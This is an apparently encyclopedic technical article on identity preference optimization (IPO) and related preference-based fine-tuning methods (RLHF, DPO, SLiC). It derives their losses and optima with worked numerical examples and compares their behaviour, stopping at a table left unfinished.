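# Identity policy optimization (IPO) and preference-based fine-tuning of language models

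## How language models are trained on preferences

Identity policy optimization (IPO), or identity preference optimization, is a loss function for fine-tuning a language model on pairs of responses in which a rater preferred one to the other. Azar, Rowland and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed it in October 2023 and published it in 2024 in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. They meant it to correct direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method whose penalty for drifting from the starting model can become ineffective when every rater prefers the same answer. Both methods developed from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and IPO is hard to understand without knowing RLHF.

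In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained software agents to play Atari games and move simulated robots, using people's choices between pairs of clips one or two seconds long. Ziegler and colleagues (2019) and Stiennon and colleagues (2020) applied the method to text, mainly summaries. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used it to train InstructGPT to follow a wide range of instructions. Raters preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter version of InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. In May 2023, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, which showed how to train language models on preferences without reinforcement learning.

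Developers now use preference training alongside a newer kind of reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct mathematical answers or programs that pass their tests. In *Lecture 6* of a 2026 course on RLHF, Lambert says that several open models of 2025 used DPO after supervised fine-tuning, as a stage that took little compute, and that one of them, LFM2, followed it with reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Lambert adds that most labs have the engineers to get higher peak performance with other methods.

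### One question, two answers

Suppose a language model receives the prompt "Why do we have leap years?", written x. It might respond, "The Earth needs about 365¼ days to circle the Sun, so an extra day every four years keeps the calendar in step with the seasons." Or it might respond, "A leap year has 366 days and comes every four years." Most people would pick the first response because the second doesn't explain why we have leap years. One such judgement, stored with the prompt and both responses, is a preference pair. The response that won is usually written y_w, and the one that lost y_l.

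A language model generates one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The product of the probabilities of the tokens in a response y is the probability of the whole response given the prompt x, written π(y|x). A model treated as a distribution over complete responses to a prompt is called a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. Training starts from a policy and keeps a frozen copy of it, the *reference policy* π_ref. This is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, which is training on good example answers.

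Suppose π_ref tends to produce short factual replies and generates B three times as often as A. Real responses have very small probabilities, but only the ratio of A's probability to B's will matter below. We can therefore treat A and B as the only possible responses, with probabilities 0.25 and 0.75.

The responses in a preference pair come from a sampling distribution, μ. In the standard setup, μ is the reference policy. In practice, people often reuse public datasets of responses generated by another model. When that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues first fine-tune their reference policy on the preferred responses to reduce the mismatch between it and μ.

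### From choices to scores

Raters disagree, so the basic quantity is a preference probability, p(y ≻ y′ | x): the chance that a randomly chosen rater prefers y to y′. The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, assumes that every response has a score r(x, y) and that the difference between two scores fixes this probability:

p(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

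The function σ is the sigmoid, which turns any number into a probability. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds of a win.

If A has a score of 2.0 and B has a score of 0.9, the difference is 1.1, and σ(1.1) = 0.75, so 75% of raters prefer A. A difference of 2.2 gives 90%, and 4.6 gives 99%, but no finite difference gives 100%. Adding the same constant to both scores doesn't change the percentage, because the formula uses only the difference between them.

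This assumption is stronger than it looks. If 75% of raters prefer A to B and 75% prefer B to a third response C, the differences add up to 2.2, so the model must predict that 90% prefer A to C. Real raters' preferences need not fit that prediction. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point to cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A), which arise when different qualities decide different comparisons, and to groups of raters with different tastes.

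A *reward model* is a network that computes the score. Typically it is a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an extra layer on top that outputs a single number. Fitting it is logistic regression on the preference pairs, which means minimising

L(r) = −E[ log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) ]

where E is the average over the dataset. While A and B have equal scores, a vote for A costs log 2, or 0.69. With A ahead by 1.1 the cost falls to 0.29, and with B ahead by 1.1 it is 1.39. If four raters see the pair and three choose A, the average cost is lowest when the difference is log 3, which is the same 1.1, and the model then predicts 75%.

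Christiano and colleagues added a safeguard to this method by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes at a constant rate even when the comparison is obvious. The predicted preference then can't exceed 95%, so a single mistaken label adds at most −log 0.05, about 3.0, to the loss, however far apart the two scores are. When every rater agrees, the best fit is still an infinite difference in scores, but the researchers also penalized large network weights, which discourages such large differences. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues fitted the reward model to rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts.

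### High scores on a leash

With a reward model in hand, RLHF looks for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[ r(x, y) ] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average score of the responses that the policy writes. The second is a penalty for leaving the reference policy. It uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio of the two policies over responses from the new one:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E[ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ], with y drawn from π

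The divergence is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π gives more probability to responses that are unlikely under π_ref. If training changed the split between A and B from 25/75 to 75/25, the divergence would be 0.75 · log 3 + 0.25 · log(1/3), or about 0.55. The training objective subtracts τ times the divergence, where τ is the regularisation strength. Many papers, including Rafailov and colleagues', write β instead of τ.

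The penalty on drift helps prevent over-optimisation, in which true quality falls while the reward model's score keeps rising. The reward model was trained only on responses like those in its dataset, so its scores are unreliable for responses far from them, and a search for high scores will find responses that it overrates. Rafailov and colleagues give variety as a second reason for the penalty. Without it, the best policy under J is one that always gives its top-scoring response. It would write A every time, although a quarter of the raters prefer B.

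Maximising J takes some machinery. The average runs over text that the policy samples, and because text consists of discrete tokens, there is no gradient to follow straight through the sampling step. The standard tool is proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm from 2017. In each round:

1. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each response, and the training program subtracts τ · log(π/π_ref) from the score.
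3. Another network, the value model, estimates what score to expect. Responses that beat the estimate become more probable and the others less so.
4. PPO limits how far a single update can move the policy (hence "proximal"), and the next round starts with fresh responses.

### The closed form, and DPO

The best policy under J has an exact formula. For a single prompt, write the objective as a sum over all possible responses:

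J = Σ_y π(y|x) · [ r(x, y) − τ log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ]

Since r/τ equals log e^(r/τ), the reward can go inside the logarithm:

J = −τ Σ_y π(y|x) · log( π(y|x) / ( π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/τ) ) )

This is almost a KL divergence. The trouble is that the quantities in the denominator do not add up to one over all responses, so they are not a probability distribution. Let Z(x) be their sum, and divide by it:

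π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · e^(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x)

The objective then becomes

J = τ log Z(x) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_opt)

The first term does not depend on π. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when its two distributions are identical, so the maximum is at π = π_opt. The best policy is the reference policy with every probability multiplied by e^(r/τ) and then rescaled so that they sum to 1.

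For the leap-year pair, the reference odds of A against B are 1 to 3, and the score difference of 1.1 multiplies them by 3^(1/τ). The best policy's odds are therefore even at τ = 1 and 3 to 1 in favour of A at τ = 0.5. At τ = 2, the best policy still favours B, as the reference policy does, and writes A 37% of the time.

Nobody can use the formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could produce. Rafailov and colleagues ran it backwards. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

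r(x, y) = τ log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + τ log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards. Both responses answer the same prompt, so τ log Z(x) is the same in both and cancels:

r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) = τ h, where h = log( π_opt(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π_opt(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) )

The quantity h is the log-ratio gap. It measures how much further the policy leans towards the preferred response, in log-odds, than the reference policy does. Put the policy in training where π_opt stands, put τh into the reward model's loss, and the result is DPO:

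L_DPO(π) = −E[ log σ( τ h ) ]

So DPO is the same logistic regression as before, with the language model's log-probabilities in place of a separate score. This substitution doesn't restrict which Bradley-Terry preferences can be represented. Rafailov and colleagues prove that each set of these preferences corresponds to exactly one policy, as long as τ is positive and π_ref gives every response some probability.

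A gradient step on this loss raises the log-probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, with weight τ · σ(−τh). At the start, h is zero and the sigmoid factor is one half. The factor shrinks as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly and grows towards one if the policy strongly favours the wrong response. Without this weighting, the model could degenerate in practice.

SLiC-HF, another method from 2023 that skips the reinforcement learning, applies a different loss to the same gap. Raheja and Pochhi write this loss as a hinge, max(0, 1 − τh). Once τh reaches 1, the loss is zero and the pair stops influencing the policy.

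Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on models of up to six billion parameters. In one experiment, a sentiment classifier labelled the pairs, so the true reward was known. DPO reached a higher reward than PPO at every level of KL divergence, even when PPO used the classifier itself as its reward. Both methods have the same objective here, so the gap partly reflects how well PPO optimized it. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 judged DPO's summaries better than human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting. DPO's inventors ran these comparisons themselves, on models that are small by today's standards.

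### What each method costs to run

Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024) write in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* that PPO must hold four models in memory at once and generate new text at every step, while DPO needs two models and generates no text during training.

| Stage | Models in memory | Text generated during training |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting a reward model | Reward model | None; fixed pairs |
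| PPO | Policy, reference, reward model, value model | New responses at every step |
| DPO | Policy, reference | None; fixed pairs |
| DPO with stored reference probabilities | Policy | None; fixed pairs |

For each pair of responses, DPO uses the log-probabilities of both responses under the policy and under the reference model. The reference model never changes, so a program can compute its two log-probabilities once and save them, which Lambert says cuts peak memory by about half. IPO's loss uses the same four log-probabilities and needs the same computing resources. With both methods, however, the data stay fixed while the policy changes, unless the trainer collects new pairs during training.

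### When DPO and RLHF share an optimum

Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO by assuming that the Bradley-Terry model correctly describes the raters. Azar and colleagues show that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy even when this assumption is false. For any reward function r with closed-form optimal policy π_r, the reward model's loss at r equals the DPO loss at π_r. Every policy that gives every response a nonzero probability is the π_r of some r, so minimising one loss also minimises the other. The proof requires a finite minimiser, so it does not cover cases where a response wins all its comparisons.

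Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, disagree. They argue that the equivalence holds only if the best RLHF policy itself ranks the preferred response first, which requires

log( π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) > −( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ) / τ

The leap-year pair at τ = 2 violates this condition because the left side is −1.1 and the right side is −0.55. RLHF's best policy, as computed above, writes A 37% of the time. When three in four raters choose A, DPO's loss is lowest where σ(2h) = 0.75, which gives h = 0.55. Adding h to the reference policy's log-odds of −1.1 gives log-odds of −0.55 for A, so DPO's best policy also writes A 37% of the time. The optima coincide in a case that the theorem excludes, so this example does not contradict Azar and colleagues' result.

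Yang and colleagues correctly point out that if the reference policy is poor enough and τ is large enough, the best policy still favours the response that raters rejected, and the DPO loss can fall a long way without changing that. But this applies to both methods, and they acknowledge it for RLHF, where they call the outcome an optimal trade-off. Their own method adds constraints that push the probability of the preferred response above that of the rejected one.

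A more practical limit is what the networks can represent. The equivalence proof lets the reward and the policy be any functions at all, and real networks are not so free. InstructGPT, for instance, paired a 6-billion-parameter reward model with a 175-billion-parameter policy. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, worked out what happens with unlimited data:

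- If both the reward model and the policy can represent the truth, RLHF and DPO tie.
- If only the policy falls short, RLHF still finds the best policy available, and DPO may miss it.
- If only the reward model falls short, DPO finds the optimum and RLHF may miss it.
- If both fall short, either can win, though they tie when the two families of functions match one to one.

With limited data, RLHF can outperform DPO even when both networks are adequate. Shi and colleagues constructed a task in which the reward depends on only k of d features. From n comparisons, DPO's estimation error is at least of order d/n, while the error of a reward model fitted to use few features is roughly k log d / n. With 10 relevant features out of 10,000, the difference is about a hundredfold, ignoring constants. Because they designed the task to favor methods that exploit sparsity, the result proves that such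 a gap can exist but doesn't establish how large it is for real preferences.

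## The IPO objective and how it is derived

The proof that DPO and RLHF have the same optimal policy does not cover the case where a response wins every comparison. Real datasets contain many such cases, and Azar and colleagues designed IPO to handle them. They defined a family of objectives that includes RLHF's, identified the function in it that causes the problem, and replaced it with a simpler one.

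### A family of objectives

Azar and colleagues write the objective directly in terms of preference probabilities, without scores. For a single prompt, Ψ-preference optimisation (ΨPO) maximises

J_Ψ(π) = E[ Ψ( p(y ≻ y′) ) ] − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref), with y drawn from π and y′ from μ

The policy generates a response y, and a second response y′ is drawn from the sampling distribution. Ψ converts the probability that y is preferred over y′ into a reward, and it can be any non-decreasing function of that probability.

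One choice of Ψ gives back RLHF. Let Ψ be the logit, Ψ(q) = log( q / (1 − q) ), which converts a probability into log-odds. If the Bradley-Terry model holds, the log-odds that y beats y′ are r(y) − r(y′), and the expected reward of y is

E[ Ψ( p(y ≻ y′) ) ] = r(y) − E[ r(y′) ], with y′ drawn from μ

The last term doesn't depend on y, and adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the optimal policy. So this version of ΨPO has the same optimum as RLHF, and therefore as DPO.

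Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, give a separate argument for objectives of this kind. They set two conditions for scoring a model by preference data alone. With only one prompt, one response and one opponent, the score must increase with the probability p that the response wins. With many, each comparison must count in proportion to how often it occurs. They prove that the only scores that meet both conditions are averages of Ψ(p) for some strictly increasing Ψ. This supports maximising some form of win rate, but it doesn't determine which Ψ to use. They also show that if the Bradley-Terry model holds and there is no KL penalty, every strictly increasing Ψ leads to the same best policy. The choice of Ψ therefore matters for how the reward trades off against the penalty, and for preferences that don't fit the Bradley-Terry model.

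### What goes wrong when every rater agrees

The logit has no upper limit. Raising a response's chance of winning from 50% to 60% adds 0.41 to its logit, and so does raising it from 99% to 99.33%. An objective built on the logit rewards both improvements equally, which Azar and colleagues suggest may be undesirable.

At p = 1 the logit is infinite, so the difference in Bradley-Terry scores is infinite too. It stays infinite when divided by any finite τ, so the best policy gives the losing response zero probability. If every rater picks A in the leap-year example, the best policy never produces B, whether τ is 0.1 or 100, even though the reference policy produces B three times out of four.

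This can happen even when raters disagree. Suppose 80% of them prefer A. If the dataset has only one vote on the pair, the observed preference will be 100% for A or 100% for B. With three votes, the chance of a unanimous result is still 52%. A single vote will go to B one time in five, and the DPO loss then keeps falling as the policy's probability of generating A goes to zero.

In *Explicit Preference Optimization*, Hu, Kong and colleagues (2025) point out that some public datasets have this form, with two responses and one label per prompt. They show that, for any τ, the policies that minimise DPO's loss on such data do not depend on the reference policy. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* (2024) analyses a single pair and likewise finds that DPO drives the losing response's probability to zero.

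These results describe the minimum of the loss, but training normally stops well short of it. The sigmoid factor in DPO's gradient, σ(−τh), falls to 0.01 when τh reaches 4.6, which happens at a gap h of 46 when τ = 0.1 but at only 4.6 when τ = 1. A larger τ therefore slows training at a smaller gap, and the policy ends up closer to the reference. Hu and colleagues accept that DPO policies often behave this way in practice, and attribute it to implicit constraints in training. Azar and colleagues mention early stopping as a partial remedy, but then the outcome depends on when training stops, and τ no longer has the meaning the derivation gave it.

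RLHF suffers less from this problem because penalties like the one Christiano and colleagues put on network weights keep the reward model's scores finite, so it underfits unanimous preferences. With finite rewards, the KL penalty can still hold the policy near the reference. Suppose the difference in scores stops at 4.6 for a pair on which everyone agreed. The optimal policy's log-odds of the preferred response then exceed the reference policy's by 4.6/τ. At τ = 10 that is 0.46, which raises the odds by only 58%. DPO has no separate reward model, so it loses this accidental protection. *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation* proposes restoring it by distilling an explicit reward model into the policy, which helps avoid the degenerate optimum.

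### Using the probability itself

Azar and colleagues' solution is to choose a Ψ with an upper limit. The simplest is the identity function, Ψ(q) = q, which leaves the probability as it is. The objective becomes

J_IPO(π) = p(π ≻ μ) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where p(π ≻ μ) is the chance that a rater prefers the policy's response to one from the sampling distribution. This is the RLHF objective with a particular reward, the average win rate p(y ≻ μ). Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so those of two responses can't differ by more than 1, and the best policy can't multiply the reference odds between them by more than e^(1/τ). *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) explains the difference from DPO in the same way: DPO's implicit reward is unbounded and can dominate the KL term, while IPO's preferences are bounded.

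Azar and colleagues named the method Identity-PO, or IPO, after the identity function. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024), by several of the same researchers, calls the method both "identity policy optimisation" and "identity preference optimisation". *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the second name for it and describes it as widely used. A paper titled *IPO* by Garg, Singh and colleagues (2025) introduced an unrelated method, "implicit preference optimization". In that method, a language model judges its own responses by the probability it gives to the word "Yes" when asked whether each one is suitable, then trains on the resulting pairs with DPO.

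### From the objective to a loss

One could maximise J_IPO with reinforcement learning, after training a model to estimate average win rates. Azar and colleagues wanted to avoid both steps, as DPO does. They began with the closed-form optimum of RLHF and put the average win rate where the score had been:

π_opt(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(p(y ≻ μ)/τ) / Z

As in the derivation of DPO, Z cancels in a comparison of two responses. If h(y, y′) is the log-ratio gap between any two responses, preferred or not, the best policy has

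h(y, y′) = ( p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ) ) / τ

There is one such equation for every pair of responses, and the best policy satisfies them all. To turn them into something a computer can minimise, Azar and colleagues took the squared error and averaged it over pairs from the sampling distribution:

L(π) = E[ ( h(y, y′) − ( p(y ≻ μ) − p(y′ ≻ μ) ) / τ )² ], with y and y′ drawn from μ

This loss is zero at the best policy. Unfortunately, nobody knows the win rates. Estimating even one of them would take many comparisons against many opponents, and a typical dataset has one label per pair. Let I(y, y′) be that label: 1 if the rater preferred y and 0 if not. Azar and colleagues replaced the whole difference in win rates with the label:

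E[ ( h(y, y′) − I(y, y′)/τ )² ]

For a particular pair, the average label can differ from the difference in win rates. If 80% of raters prefer y to y′, the label averages 0.8, while the two win rates might differ by only 0.3. These errors cancel over all pairs, and Azar and colleagues prove that the two losses differ only by a constant.

To see why, let u(y) be log( π(y)/π_ref(y) ), so that h(y, y′) = u(y) − u(y′), and write p_y for p(y ≻ μ). Both squares contain the same h². Both also contain a term that doesn't involve the policy, which can be ignored. So it is enough to compare the cross terms. With the label, the cross term is

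E[ h · I ] = E[ u(y) · p_y ] − E[ u(y′) · (1 − p_y′) ] = E[ u(y) · (2p_y − 1) ]

since averaging the label over all opponents of y gives y's win rate, and averaging it over all opponents of y′ gives one minus the win rate of y′. With the win rates, it is

E[ h · (p_y − p_y′) ] = 2E[ u(y) · p_y ] − 2E[ u(y) ] · E[ p_y ] = E[ u(y) · (2p_y − 1) ]

since a random response from μ beats another random response from μ half the time, so that E[ p_y ] is one half.

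This proof assumes that both responses are drawn independently from the same distribution. If a dataset always pairs a strong model's response with a weak model's, for example, the policy that minimizes the loss may not be the best policy under J_IPO. The proof also depends on using the identity function, because a single vote is an unbiased estimate of p but can't serve as an estimate of the logit of p, since the logit of 0 or 1 is infinite.

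All that remains is to use each row of the dataset in both orders. Read with the winner first, the label is 1 and the error is (h − 1/τ)². Read with the loser first, the label is 0 and the error is h². Their average is

½ · [ (h − 1/τ)² + h² ] = ( h − 1/(2τ) )² + 1/(4τ²)

The last term is a constant, so it can go. What is left is the IPO loss:

L_IPO(π) = E[ ( h − 1/(2τ) )² ]

where h is now the gap between the preferred response and the other one, as in DPO. Using both orders also reduces the variance of the estimate.

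IPO therefore regresses the log-ratio gap onto a fixed target, 1/(2τ). At τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so training aims to make the odds of the preferred response against the other about 148 times their value under the reference policy. IPO's loss rises again if the gap exceeds the target, whereas DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap grows.

A drawback of the squared error is that its gradient can be large at the start of training. When h is zero, the slope has magnitude 1/τ for IPO's loss and τ/2 for DPO's, which at τ = 0.1 gives 10 and 0.05. Hu and colleagues warn that the target and the reference model's log-ratio between the two responses can be arbitrarily large, which can destabilise training.

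### How a fixed target can reflect the strength of a preference

It may seem odd that the target is the same for every pair, however strongly raters feel about it. The strength of a preference enters through repeated or overlapping comparisons. Suppose that a share p of raters choose y₁ over y₂. Then a share p of the labels have a target of 1/(2τ) for the gap between y₁ and y₂, and the rest have a target of −1/(2τ). The squared error is lowest at the average of the targets:

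h = p/(2τ) − (1 − p)/(2τ) = (p − ½)/τ

With more than two responses, a policy can't always match the gap that each pair would have if fitted separately. Suppose that 80% of raters prefer A to B, 80% prefer B to C, and 80% prefer A to C. Fitted separately, each pair would have a gap of 0.3/τ, but the gap between A and C must equal the sum of the other two. If each pair comes up equally often, the least-squares compromise is 0.2/τ for A over B, 0.2/τ for B over C, and 0.4/τ for A over C. The average win rates of A, B and C against a uniform sampling distribution, counting a response against itself as a tie, are 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Dividing the differences between these win rates by τ gives the same three gaps, so fitting to single labels recovers the differences in win rates, as the proof showed.

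If each pair has one label and nothing else in the data bears on it, there are no labels to average, and the best gap is 1/(2τ) in favour of the preferred response, whether 51% or 100% of raters would have agreed. IPO limits the damage a single noisy label can do, but it doesn't identify which labels are noisy.

### When the minimum is unique

Azar and colleagues prove that L has exactly one minimum, global or local, and that it is the best policy under J_IPO. The theorem requires μ and π_ref to give positive probability to the same set of responses, and it considers only policies that do so too. The proof gives each response its own adjustable logit, or unnormalised log-probability. The loss is a convex quadratic function of these logits, and it is flat only in the direction that adds the same number to every logit. Moving in that direction leaves the policy unchanged, so only one policy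 minimises the loss.

The result fails without the condition on μ. In an example from Azar and colleagues, there are three possible responses and the reference policy is uniform, but the sampling distribution only produces y₁ and y₂. The loss then determines the ratio of the policy's probabilities for y₁ and y₂ but does not constrain the probability of y₃. If every rater prefers y₁ and τ is 0.5, the ratio should be e, about 2.7. A policy can achieve this by producing y₁ 73% of the time and y₂ 27% of the time, or by producing them 7.3% and 2.7% of the time and y₃ the other 90%.

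Language models resemble the counterexample much more than the setting of the theorem, because a dataset contains only a few of the vast number of possible responses to each prompt, and a network can't adjust the logit of each response separately. Zhang and Ranganath count ΨPO as a way of optimising win rate directly, but they exclude the IPO loss because a policy can reduce it without improving its win rate.

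### IPO and DPO on two responses

The simplest way to compare the methods is with two responses, y₁ and y₂, and a reference policy that writes each half the time. If a share p of raters prefer y₁, the optimal gaps are

IPO: h = (p − ½)/τ  DPO: h = logit(p)/τ

The average win rates give the same gap for IPO as averaging the labels did above. With a uniform μ, the average win rate is ¼ + p/2 for y₁ and ¾ − p/2 for y₂, a difference of p − ½. Under the best policy, y₁ has probability σ(h).

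| Share preferring y₁ | IPO gap × τ | DPO gap × τ | DPO gap ÷ IPO gap | Probability of y₁ at τ = 1, IPO | Probability of y₁ at τ = 1, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.10 | 0.41 | 4.1 | 52% | 60% |
| 0.8 | 0.30 | 1.39 | 4.6 | 57% | 80% |
| 0.99 | 0.49 | 4.60 | 9.4 | 62% | 99% |
| 1 | 0.50 | infinite | infinite | 62% | 100% |

Azar and colleagues designed IPO for the case in the bottom row. DPO's optimal policy always generates y₁, whatever the value of τ. IPO's optimal policy generates y₁ 99.3% of the time at τ = 0.1, 62% at τ = 1 and 51% at τ = 10, so τ controls the distance from the reference policy as intended.

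The other rows show that the same τ regularises DPO and IPO differently. Near p = ½, the logit rises four times as fast as the probability, so DPO's gap is about four times IPO's at the same τ, and DPO at a given τ behaves like IPO at τ/4. No single conversion works for all p, because the ratio between the gaps grows as raters agree more, and at p = 1 DPO's gap is infinite while IPO's is finite.

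In the leap-year example, three quarters of raters prefer A, so IPO's gap at τ = 1 is 0.25. Its best policy therefore writes A only 30% of the time, while DPO's writes A half the time. IPO's policy would reach one half at a τ of about 0.23.

In one comparison on real preference data, Hu and colleagues set the parameter to 0.1 for both methods. In another, they used the best values from earlier work, which were 0.05 for DPO and 0.5 for IPO. This tenfold difference is in the opposite direction from the factor of four but does not contradict it, because the factor of four applies where labels average out to a preference near one half. With one label per pair, IPO at 0.5 has a target gap of 1, and DPO has no finite target.

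Hu and colleagues also describe how IPO's best policy approaches the reference policy as τ grows, and approaches one that always gives the top response as τ shrinks to zero. DPO's best policy does the same only if no preference in the data is unanimous. Hu and colleagues would prefer a method whose policy at small τ matches the raters' split, giving y₁ 60% of the time if 60% of raters prefer it. They prove that neither IPO, DPO, nor any other loss of the same broad form can do this in general.

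### What dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption changes

IPO's derivation, unlike DPO's, does not assume that raters' preferences follow the Bradley-Terry model. Even when that assumption is false, the two methods rank responses the same way given enough data.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study what a reward model learns when preferences depend on something that isn't in its input, such as who the rater is. They prove that with unlimited data and pairs sampled uniformly at random, a Bradley-Terry fit ranks responses by their average win rate, known in voting theory as the Borda count. They credit Rajkumar and Agarwal with similar results from 2014. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) repeats the proof without the regularisation term. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues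 (2025) extend the result to DPO and to any sampling distribution. They show that the ratio π/π_ref that DPO learns ranks responses by their average win rate against μ, and note that IPO uses that win rate as its objective.

The reason is short. Where the Bradley-Terry loss is lowest, its slope with respect to each score is zero, which works out as

E[ σ( r(y) − r(y′) ) ] = p(y ≻ μ), with y′ drawn from μ

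The predicted average win rate of each response equals its actual average win rate. The predicted rate is the same increasing function of the score r(y) for every response, so a response with a higher actual win rate must have a higher score, even if the model mispredicts individual comparisons.

For example, the preferences among the three responses from before don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, which would predict that far more than 80% of raters prefer A to C. DPO's gaps are about 0.97/τ for A over B, the same for B over C, and 1.94/τ for A over C. DPO ranks the responses in the same order as IPO, but its gaps are nearly five times as large.

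With a uniform reference policy, the two methods rank the responses in the same order and differ only in the size of the gaps between them. If the reference policy is not uniform, the size of the gap can determine which response the trained policy writes most often. At τ = 0.5 in the leap-year example, DPO's best policy has switched to favouring A, while IPO's still favours B.

Allowing for cyclic preferences, which *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* lists as an advantage of IPO, makes only a limited difference. J_IPO remains meaningful when raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, but it still reduces each response to one number, its win rate. If all three majorities are the same size and the sampling distribution is uniform, every win rate is one half, and both IPO and DPO return the reference policy. By dropping the assumption, IPO mainly gains the limit on the size of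 the gaps, along with an objective that has a plain meaning for any set of preferences.

Both methods also share the weaknesses of average win rate as a measure of quality. It gives each person's preference equal weight, regardless of how much is at stake for them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, the US aid programme for low-income students, but a minority badly needs the information. The answer that mentions the grants has the lower win rate, so training makes it less likely.

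A response's win rate also depends on which responses it is compared with. Shirali and colleagues construct a case with two equally common types of rater, one favouring y₁ and the other y₂. A third response, y₃, makes up a small part of the sampling distribution, and y₁ and y₂ share the rest equally. Increasing the share of y₃ from 2% to 4% changes DPO's top-ranked response from y₂ to y₁, even though the raters' preferences stay the same. The win rates of y₁ and y₂ cross when y₃ makes up about 3.7% of the samples, so IPO's ranking of the two changes at that share. Chen and colleagues analyse how IPO depends on the sampling distribution and find that sampling suited to the problem can give stronger guarantees about the ranking, while skewed sampling from the policy being trained can make that policy concentrate too heavily on a few responses.

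## What the IPO loss constrains and what it leaves free

Azar and colleagues write that IPO, unlike DPO, "always regularizes its solution towards" the reference policy. Their uniqueness theorem supports this when the compared responses cover everything the reference policy can generate. With real data, IPO still gives the log-ratio gap of every pair a finite target, but the claim needs qualifying because the loss depends only on responses in the dataset, while the KL divergence depends on every response the policy can generate.

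### Three losses on one quantity

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats preference training as classification. Given two responses, a classifier predicts which one the rater chose. The log-ratio gap h can serve as the prediction, which is right when h is positive and wrong when it is negative. Counting mistakes would give a loss that is flat except for a jump at h = 0, so gradient descent could not use it. Statisticians have long replaced such counts with convex functions, and DPO, SLiC and IPO use three of the standard ones. The whole family can be written as E[ f(βh) ], where f slopes downwards at zero.

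| Method | f(z) | Name in statistics | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | log(1 + e^(−z)) | Logistic loss | τh |
| SLiC | max(0, 1 − z) | Hinge loss | τh |
| IPO | (z − 1)² | Squared loss | 2τh |

Their β is the same as τ for DPO and SLiC. For IPO it is 2τ, because

(2τh − 1)² = 4τ² · ( h − 1/(2τ) )²

The factor 4τ² rescales the gradient but does not move the minimum. Comparing DPO and IPO "at the same β" therefore gives IPO half of DPO's τ.

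This view gives a second derivation of IPO. For any f in the family, the policy that minimises the loss is RLHF's best policy for whichever reward minimises E[ f( r(y_w) − r(y_l) ) ]. With the squared loss, the best reward for a response is twice its average win rate, plus a constant. Dividing this reward by β = 2τ gives the win rate over τ, plus a constant, which is the exponent in IPO's best policy.

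### A preference term and a penalty

Neither DPO nor IPO has a separate penalty for leaving the reference policy. To find the penalty inside the loss, Tang and colleagues expand it around h = 0, where training starts:

f(βh) ≈ f(0) + f′(0) · βh + ½ f″(0) · β²h²

Since f′(0) is negative, the middle term falls as the policy favours the preferred response more strongly. The last term grows as h moves away from zero in either direction, so it penalises any change in the odds between the two responses.

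For IPO the expansion is exact, because the loss is already a quadratic. For DPO it is an approximation:

IPO: h² − h/τ + constant

DPO: (τ²/8) · ( h² − 4h/τ ) + constant

The bracket in DPO's line is IPO's expression with τ/4 in place of τ, the same factor of four that appeared when raters were almost evenly split. This match holds only while τh is small. At τh = 1, DPO's loss is 0.313 and the quadratic approximation gives 0.318. At τh = 4, the loss is 0.018, but the approximation gives 0.693, the same value as at τh = 0. DPO therefore has a squared penalty only near the reference policy. SLiC's hinge is linear near zero, so it has no squared penalty there.

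### When the gap is already large

The table shows how strongly each loss pushes on the gap at τ = 0.1. Each value is the negative of the loss's slope, so a positive value means the loss widens the gap and a negative value means it narrows the gap. The IPO column uses Tang and colleagues' scaling, which here multiplies the original loss by 0.04.

| Gap h | DPO | SLiC | IPO |
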